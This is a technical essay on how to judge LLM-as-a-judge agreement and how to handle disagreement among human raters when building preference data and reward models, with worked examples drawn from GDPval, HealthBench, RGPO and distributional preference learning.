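An automated judge's agreement with people is easier to interpret alongside people's agreement with one another. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports both for work products such as slide decks and spreadsheets. OpenAI built the GDPval benchmark from tasks in 44 occupations, and its human graders have professional experience in the occupation they grade. Two experts agreed on 71% of comparisons, and an automated grader agreed with an expert on 66%.

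Patwardhan and colleagues describe the grader as only five percentage points below the experts, but it may have more room to improve than that. When experts agree 71% of the time, the two-answer formula puts the best possible result between 71% and 82%, so the grader could be five to sixteen points below it. This range is rough because experts could also call ties.

The 66% should also be compared with what a grader could score by always choosing the human's work. The strongest of the seven models tested won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with a human professional's work, so experts preferred the human's work in the other 52.4%. The other models lost more often. If the 66% comes from comparisons like these, a grader that always chose the human's work would agree with experts more than half the time. OpenAI released the grader as an experimental tool and still recommends using human experts,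 even though they took over an hour per comparison.

HealthBench is a medical benchmark in which physicians and automated graders judge whether a response meets written criteria. It reports agreement as balanced F1. *LiveMedBench* (2026), which follows the same protocol, explains that this is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so that the more common label can't dominate. For two raters, the F1 score for a label is the number of items they both gave it to, divided by the average number each gave it to. In the earlier example of mostly safe responses, F1 is 0.97 for "safe" and 0.40 for "unsafe", so balanced F1 is 0.68, although raw agreement is 94%.

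When two raters use each label at the same rate as each other, balanced F1 is exactly halfway between kappa and 1. If they choose at random, their expected balanced F1 is about 0.5, however common each label is. A balanced F1 of 0.7 corresponds to a kappa of only 0.4.

*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, compares graders with physicians on 52 cases from HealthBench's public data. The graders' balanced F1 against the physicians was 0.667 to 0.674, while the physicians' agreement with one another was 0.728. If chance is 0.5, the graders' scores were about three quarters as far above chance as the physicians' score. GDPval's grader reached a similar fraction if chance is 50% there too. The sample is small, and *JHealthBench-L* calls this check indirect.

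For its Japanese data, *JHealthBench-L* compares graders with the final labels, but its reference line is the agreement between two physicians, a balanced F1 of 0.756. Those physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898 against the final labels, which settled their disagreements. A grader that scored 0.80 would be above the reference line but below both physicians. The physicians have an unfair advantage in this comparison, because their own judgements helped determine the final labels. Comparing the grader and one physician with a third physician's labels would be fairer.

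### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

To compare a judge fairly with a human rater, the alternative annotator test sets aside one rater at a time and checks whether that person or the judge agrees better with the remaining raters. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) recommend using at least three human raters and 50 to 100 items.

Suppose Ana and Ben choose response A, Chloe chooses B, and the judge chooses A. If we set Chloe aside, the judge matches both remaining raters and she matches neither, so the judge wins. If we set Ana aside, she and the judge each match Ben but not Chloe, so they tie, which counts as a success for both.

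This gives the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the judge. The judge beats that person if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance for the cost of human work. Calderon and colleagues set the allowance at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters, after a correction for multiple tests.

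The allowance makes the test more lenient than its name suggests. With enough items, a judge whose share is 0.75 would beat an expert whose share is 0.90. A judge that passes may therefore be somewhat worse than a person but much cheaper.

Calderon and colleagues tried six language models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. The exception was MT-Bench, the dataset closest to preference data, in which experts chose the better of two conversations with language models. GPT-4o matched the majority label on 68% of items there, slightly more than the 66% agreement between experts, yet it beat none of the three experts. Each expert judged only about 82 conversations and each item had about two ratings, so the failure doesn't show that GPT-4o was worse than the experts. But it does show that we can conclude little from the 68% and 66% alone.

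The test requires the same raters to judge many of the same items, which is rare in preference data. Omar and colleagues therefore replace one randomly chosen human label per item with the judge's label and recompute Krippendorff's alpha. By default, the judge passes if they are confident that this raises disagreement (one minus alpha) by less than 10%. If three people have an alpha of 0.28, for example, a 10% rise in disagreement would lower it to about 0.21.

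They tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 95 with the best prompt for each. On CIFAR-10H, an image dataset with known correct labels, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as a typical person. Eight of those nine passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

This result supports using the test on tasks with right and wrong answers, but the test is less useful for many preference datasets. A judge that answers at random can pass when human alpha is below 0.1, because the loss the test permits grows with human disagreement. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend a human alpha of at least 0.2. MultiPref reached 0.28 in their sample, but preferences between generated images, videos or voices had alphas of 0.01 to 0.12. At alphas that low, passing shows mainly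 that the judge adds little to the disagreement already present among the humans.

### What a majority label hides

Many evaluations report only how often a judge matches the majority label, which is the same whether the vote was 51–49 or unanimous. Suppose all raters agree on 800 of 1,000 items, and on the other 200, a group with 60% of the raters disagrees with the other 40%. A judge that always sides with the larger group has an accuracy of 100%, although the smaller group disagrees with it on all 200 contested items. A judge that always sides with the smaller group has an accuracy of 80%, the same as a judge that sides with the larger group on the contested items but gets 200 of the undisputed ones wrong.

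With few raters, the majority label on a contested item also depends partly on chance. If 60% of people prefer A, three random raters produce a majority for A only about 65% of the time. Even a judge that always identified the population's preference would therefore score only about 65% on such items, while a judge that guessed would score 50%. If most items were easy, even a large difference in quality between judges on contested items would barely affect their overall accuracy.

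A judge can also do well on the basic form of the alternative annotator test while ignoring minority views. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, a judge that always predicts the majority vote gets a perfect average score. In Omar and colleagues' simulations of their own test, judges that followed the larger group usually passed when raters came from a larger and a smaller group with different views.

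They then ran their test on DICES-350, the chatbot safety data, first with all raters together and then within each of 13 demographic groups. Four models passed with all raters. Only one of them, Gemma-3-12B, also passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx raters.

Failing the test within a group is limited evidence against a judge, because passing requires showing that the judge does little harm, and a group may have too few ratings to show this. The test is also harder to pass in a group whose members agree closely, and Latine women were among the most cohesive raters in the GRASP analysis of the same data. Still, the pooled result did not reveal that these models might represent one group less well than the others.

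A developer can look for such failures by reporting the judge's agreement with individual raters separately for near-unanimous and closely divided items, and for each group that matters to the intended use. The developer should also report a held-out person's agreement on the same items for comparison. If the judge matches individuals 55% of the time on closely divided items and a held-out person does so 53% of the time, individual ratings on those items are hard for anyone to predict. If the judge matches one group 80% of the time and another 30%, its judgments favor the first group's preferences.

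## Dropping, weighting or keeping contested labels

A reward model's outputs often match the larger group's preferences because of how developers handled disagreement before training. They can drop contested labels, give more weight to raters who seem reliable, or keep the whole distribution of votes. Models trained on the same raters' answers can differ greatly depending on that choice.

### What a model learns from a 60–40 split

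Suppose that on many similar prompts, 60% of people prefer a direct answer and 40% prefer a cautious one. A developer collects labels from five random people per prompt and fits a Bradley–Terry model to them.

| Labels used for training | Share favouring the direct answer | Direct answer's lead in score |
|---|---|---|
| Every label, or the vote share | 60% | 0.41 |
| The majority label for each prompt | 68% | 0.77 |
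| Only prompts with a unanimous vote | 88% | 2.03 |

Majority labels exaggerate the preference for direct answers, and with very large panels every label would favour them. Keeping only unanimous prompts exaggerates it even more. Only 9% of the prompts remain, and on most of those all five raters happened to come from the larger group.

If 60% of raters prefer the direct answer, a developer can train on that vote share by minimising −[0.6 ln *P* + 0.4 ln(1 − *P*)], where *P* is the model's probability that a rater prefers the direct answer. This loss is lowest at *P* = 0.6. Training on each label separately gives the same result, except that items with more raters count for more.

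An assistant trained only to maximise an accurate reward model's score will always answer directly, rather than being cautious 40% of the time. Developers usually add a penalty for departing from the original model, but this may change little. With a typical penalty weight of 0.1, and both answers equally likely at the start, the assistant would still answer directly about 98% of the time.

If the two camps are identifiable groups, a group-specific model can do better than a single policy by learning a separate score for each. It can satisfy everyone if it knows which group each user belongs to. Recorded groups rarely match preferences that well. If 80% of one group and 40% of another, equally large group prefer the direct answer, giving each group its favourite satisfies 70% of people, compared with 60% for a single policy. If 60% of each group prefer the direct answer, separate models offer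 no improvement.

### Dropping contested items

The argument for dropping contested items is that their labels are close to random. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this on OpenAI's summary comparisons. Raters split 11–11 between two summaries of a question about a road trip, while all 22 preferred the same summary of a post about dating a married man.

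They built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each and trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model, T5-XXL, on each. One set had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one reflected the range of agreement in the full data, and one was a random sample. They tested the models on 1,267 other randomly chosen comparisons, using the original raters' labels as the standard.

The model trained on pairs with the full range of agreement was the most accurate, and the one trained on the lowest-agreement pairs was by far the least accurate. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that the two items in a high-agreement pair often differ in obvious ways, so a model trained only on such pairs learns superficial distinctions.

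They also compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table shows Kendall's rank correlations for the most accurate version of each model.

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Full range | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
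| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

High-agreement data worked best for factual consistency and less well for coherence and relevance. This may be because raters can agree on whether a summary is accurate but differ over what it should include. However, the random sample and the full-range set both mixed levels of agreement, and the random sample's correlation for factual consistency was almost twice that of the full-range set. Differences of this size may therefore depend on which 2,000 comparisons a model was trained on. The poor result for the lowest-agreement set is much clearer, since the model trained on it came last in every column.

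None of these tests measures what happens to a group that other raters consistently outvote. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention it less.

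Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from seeing this information and 20% gain ten. Mentioning the grant then benefits users by 1.2 units on average, but four in five labels oppose it. With five raters per prompt, the low-income users win the majority vote only 6% of the time. A filter that keeps only unanimous prompts would retain about one prompt in 3,000 with all five votes in favor of mentioning the grant, and a third of prompts with all five votes against.

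### Dropping raters

Developers can instead remove people whose answers seem careless. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) did this in a study of AI-generated images. Sixty crowd workers estimated the probability of preferring image X to image Y, then the probability of preferring Y to X. The two probabilities should add up to 1. Removing everyone whose total exceeded 1.1 for any pair left 29 people, who stated stronger preferences.

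This filter tests whether a person's answers are coherent, so it doesn't penalise anyone for disagreeing with the majority. But people can have firm preferences about images without understanding probability. The stronger preferences don't show that the remaining raters were more accurate, because the comparison used only the raters' own answers. Similarly, Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing less consistent raters flipped 18.6% of harm verdicts, but that doesn't show whether the new verdicts were better.

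### Weighting raters by estimated reliability

Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), which Huang and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, is meant to avoid a fixed cut-off for raters. It estimates how reliable each rater is and which response is really better, using each estimate to improve the other. The approach goes back to a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979.

1. RGPO converts each answer into a vote for one response, a vote for the other, or a tie.
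2. Each rater gets a table of nine probabilities, one for each vote they might cast under each possible "true" preference (either response or a tie).
3. Given these tables, RGPO calculates how probable each true preference is for every comparison.
4. Given those probabilities, it re-estimates each rater's table, and it repeats steps 3 and 4 until the estimates settle.
5. A rater's reliability is the average probability of voting for the true preference. The most probable true preference becomes the training label, and RGPO drops comparisons where this is a tie.

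One reliable rater can outweigh two less reliable ones. Ignoring ties, suppose two raters who are right 60% of the time choose A and one who is right 90% of the time chooses B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the odds of A are (0.6/0.4)² × (0.1/0.9), or 0.25, so the label is B, with a probability of 80%.

RGPO also gives each remaining comparison a weight. It leaves out tied votes, counts the others in proportion to their raters' reliability, and calculates the entropy of the split. The default weight is (tanh *s* + 1)/2, where *s* is one minus the entropy. A unanimous vote gets 0.88, a 3–1 split among equally reliable raters gets 0.59, and an even split gets 0.5. Normalising the weights to run from 0 to 1, a step mentioned in an appendix, may widen these gaps.

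Huang and colleagues combined RGPO with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model, and with two related methods, SimPO and IPO. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The baseline used the same training methods but counted every rater equally. They used automated judges to measure win rates against older GPT-4 models on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts) and Arena-Hard (500 prompts). The table shows some of the Llama results, with AlpacaEval 2 win rates adjusted for response length.

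| Training data and method | AlpacaEval 2, baseline | AlpacaEval 2, RGPO | Arena-Hard, baseline | Arena-Hard, RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.6% | 38.3% | 43.7% | 46.6% |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.5% | 63.3% | 36.1% | 37.6% |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.8% | 31.8% | 35.0% | 36.7% |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.6% | 40.3% | 6.1% | 26.1% |

RGPO beat the baseline in 32 of 36 comparisons across both models and all three training methods, and 15 of those gains were statistically significant. The largest gains came where ordinary training had failed. Llama won 36.9% of its Arena-Hard comparisons before any of this training, and SimPO on HelpSteer2 left it much worse than that, even with RGPO.

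The gains may come partly from RGPO dropping many more comparisons, and not only from better estimates of reliability. RGPO labels 29% of comparisons in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2 as ties, compared with 12% in both when every rater counts equally. Huang and colleagues found that RGPO did better than a filter that removes answers whose raters said they were unsure, but the filter removed only 4% of answers. A fairer control would drop as many comparisons as RGPO does, choosing those with the closest votes.

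The HelpSteer2 results are also weak evidence that RGPO can identify reliable people. The dataset doesn't identify raters, so Huang and colleagues treated all answers in the same position in the data as one rater's. They found systematic differences between positions, but each position may combine answers from many people.

### Unreliable raters and dissenting raters

RGPO's reliability scores don't distinguish careless raters from those who belong to a minority. Suppose one rater reverses 30% of labels by accident, and another firmly disagrees with the majority on 30% of items. If their disagreements are spread evenly between the two labels, both get a reliability of 70%. A rater who opposes the inferred preference 80% of the time scores even lower. In step 3, that rater's vote for B quadruples the odds of A over B, so RGPO counts a sincere dissenting vote as evidence for the other side.

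Huang and colleagues write that the inferred preference is a statistical summary and need not be the single correct answer, but their method still uses it to determine who is reliable. The method also gives low weight to the kinds of prompts that divide people. In their examples, a factual question about the Sierpinski triangle, a geometric pattern, is highly consistent, while a request for ways to keep food warm gets a low weight. A model trained this way learns less from requests for advice and creative writing.

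Developers can tell the careless rater from the dissenter by showing each of them some items twice. The dissenter gives the same label every time, but the careless rater does so only 58% of the time. If no items were repeated, developers can compare low-scoring raters with one another. Two dissenters from the same group will always agree, while two careless raters will agree 58% of the time.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose basing weights on self-consistency instead. Their score would combine measures of a rater's consistency over time and across wordings, orderings and related items. The developer could average the four measures or use only the lowest, which would let one poor result disqualify a rater. They also suggest separating the variance in ratings due to inconsistency from that due to stable differences between people. Their approach is better suited to protecting dissenters, but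 they haven't tested whether it produces better reward models.

### Predicting a range of scores

Keeping every vote preserves the 60–40 split but doesn't record how much each answer matters to people. A student who needs the Pell Grant gets no more weight than one who finds the information mildly annoying. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an ordinary reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that people prefer a response to the alternatives. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

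Borda counts also give raters a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose everyone likes a third, rambling answer least. If raters report their preferences honestly, the direct answer wins 60% of comparisons with the cautious one and all comparisons with the rambling one, for an average of 80%. The cautious answer averages 70%. But if the 40% who prefer the cautious answer claim to prefer the rambling answer to the direct one, the direct answer's average falls to 60% and the cautious answer comes first.

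Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced, predicts a range of scores for each response. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, so that

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores and can therefore represent two separate peaks. In the first version, a 60–40 split requires the difference in means to be about a quarter of the combined spread. One pair can't determine the spread itself, so the model has to infer it from comparisons with other responses.

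The predicted range lets a developer avoid responses that some people may strongly dislike. Suppose the direct answer has a mean of 0.57 and a standard deviation of 2, and the cautious one has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The direct answer still wins 60% of comparisons, but its first percentile is −4.1, compared with −2.3 for the cautious answer. A developer who ranks responses by their first percentile would choose the cautious one.

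Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. They trained reward models on both kinds of label together, without recording whether the rater had judged helpfulness or harmlessness. One test measured how often the reward model scored a harmful response higher than a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into responding harmfully. The other measured accuracy on crowd workers' helpfulness labels.

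| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Matched helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation, ranked by first percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed set of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed set of scores, ranked by first percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

When they only predicted a range, both distributional models chose harmful responses more often than the ordinary model. Ranking responses by the first percentile reduced harmful choices, but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by about two percentage points.

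The models also detected the mixture of instructions. In the first version, the response explained 53% of the variance in predicted scores for the combined data, compared with 89% for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data. But careless labels would also leave variance unexplained, so a low percentage doesn't prove that raters hold different views. The experiment mixed two instructions and did not test whether the method protects a minority of raters who follow the same instruction.

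Zhang and colleagues later trained models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to predict a range of scores, but these models were only modestly better than guessing at telling strongly contested pairs from uncontested ones. The researchers also found that ordinary reward models gave contested pairs large score differences even after training on every rater's labels. Keeping all the labels is therefore not enough to make a single-score model recognise new contested pairs.

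### A study of raters, scales and disagreement

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) compared several ways of handling disagreement in one dataset. Its 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany each rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. This gave 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses, with about three raters per response. Ratings of the same response differed in 85.3% of cases, counting any difference on the five-point scale.

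The reported demographic differences are easy to overstate. The regression tables in the extended version, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), show that men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating, which the study describes as men rating responses 18% less toxic. If half of women gave a response at least a certain rating, about 45% of men would. Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, so if half of White participants gave at least a certain rating, about 59% of Black participants would.

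Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on different versions of the data. GPT-4o-mini scored their responses, and on 50 of them its scores agreed with those of two human experts 85% of the time. For toxicity, the baseline was the same model without the DPO training. The table shows the average change on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Version of the toxicity data | Change in toxicity |
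|---|---|
| Every rating, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| Every rating, three-point scale | −0.225 |
| Every rating, two-point scale without neutral answers | −0.198 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| First rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only responses with full agreement | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority rating, so Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains a useful signal. A simpler explanation is that the gain may come mainly from using all the information about how toxic a response is. Averaging the ratings removes the disagreement about each response, yet it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. It also did much better than using the first rater's rating, although both methods give one rating per response.

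The poor result for full agreement is even harder to interpret. Only about 15% of responses, or roughly 260, would pass that filter, compared with 5,475 toxicity ratings in the full data. Unless the researchers matched the amounts of training data, the test combines the effects of dropping disagreement and having far fewer examples. Training on random samples the same size as the filtered set would separate the two.

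They also trained separate models on different groups' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and the gap between models trained on White and Black raters' ratings was similar (0.046). These results show that the choice of raters affects the model, but not that one group's ratings are better, because GPT-4o-mini may share that group's idea of emotional awareness. A fairer test would ask members of each group to judge both models.

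The study argues for preserving disagreement, but it first excluded about a quarter of its recruits for failing attention checks, finishing too quickly or giving the same answer for all five qualities. Someone who strongly agrees that a response is toxic, biased, helpful, sensitive and emotionally aware probably isn't reading, but someone who answers "neutral" to everything may be sincere. Researchers can drop careless raters and still keep disputed ratings, as long as the test for carelessness does not depend on whether a rater agrees with others.

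### Tests that contain only agreed items

A test set without contested items makes dropping them from the training data look better than it is, because even extreme overconfidence about such items would not lower a reward model's score. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark for reward models that covers several media, removed 15% of its samples because the raters, a small group of PhD students, could not reach a consensus. It reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.701, which partly reflects this filtering if it was computed only on the remaining samples.

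Suppose a test has 700 items on which people agree and 300 on which they split 60–40. One model, trained on agreed items, is right on 90% of the agreed test items and always gives its choice a probability of 95%. A second model, trained on vote shares, is right on 89% of the agreed test items and gives its choice a probability of 89% on those items. On the contested items, both models pick the majority's answer, but the first gives it a probability of 95% and the second 60%.

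| Test | Trained on agreed items | Trained on vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on agreed items | 90% | 89% |
| Accuracy on all individual labels | 81% | 80% |
| Log loss on all individual labels (lower is better) | 0.61 | 0.44 |

Restoring the contested items does not change how the models rank on accuracy, because accuracy ignores how confident a model is. Log loss takes confidence into account. It is the average of −ln of the probability the model gave to each rater's actual label, so the first model gets a large penalty whenever someone in the 40% disagrees with it.

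A test that includes only items raters agreed on is still reasonable for questions with a right answer, such as the date of a treaty. For matters of taste or values, developers should score predictions against individual labels. They should also ask people from the outvoted group to judge the finished assistant's responses. None of the training experiments described here did this.
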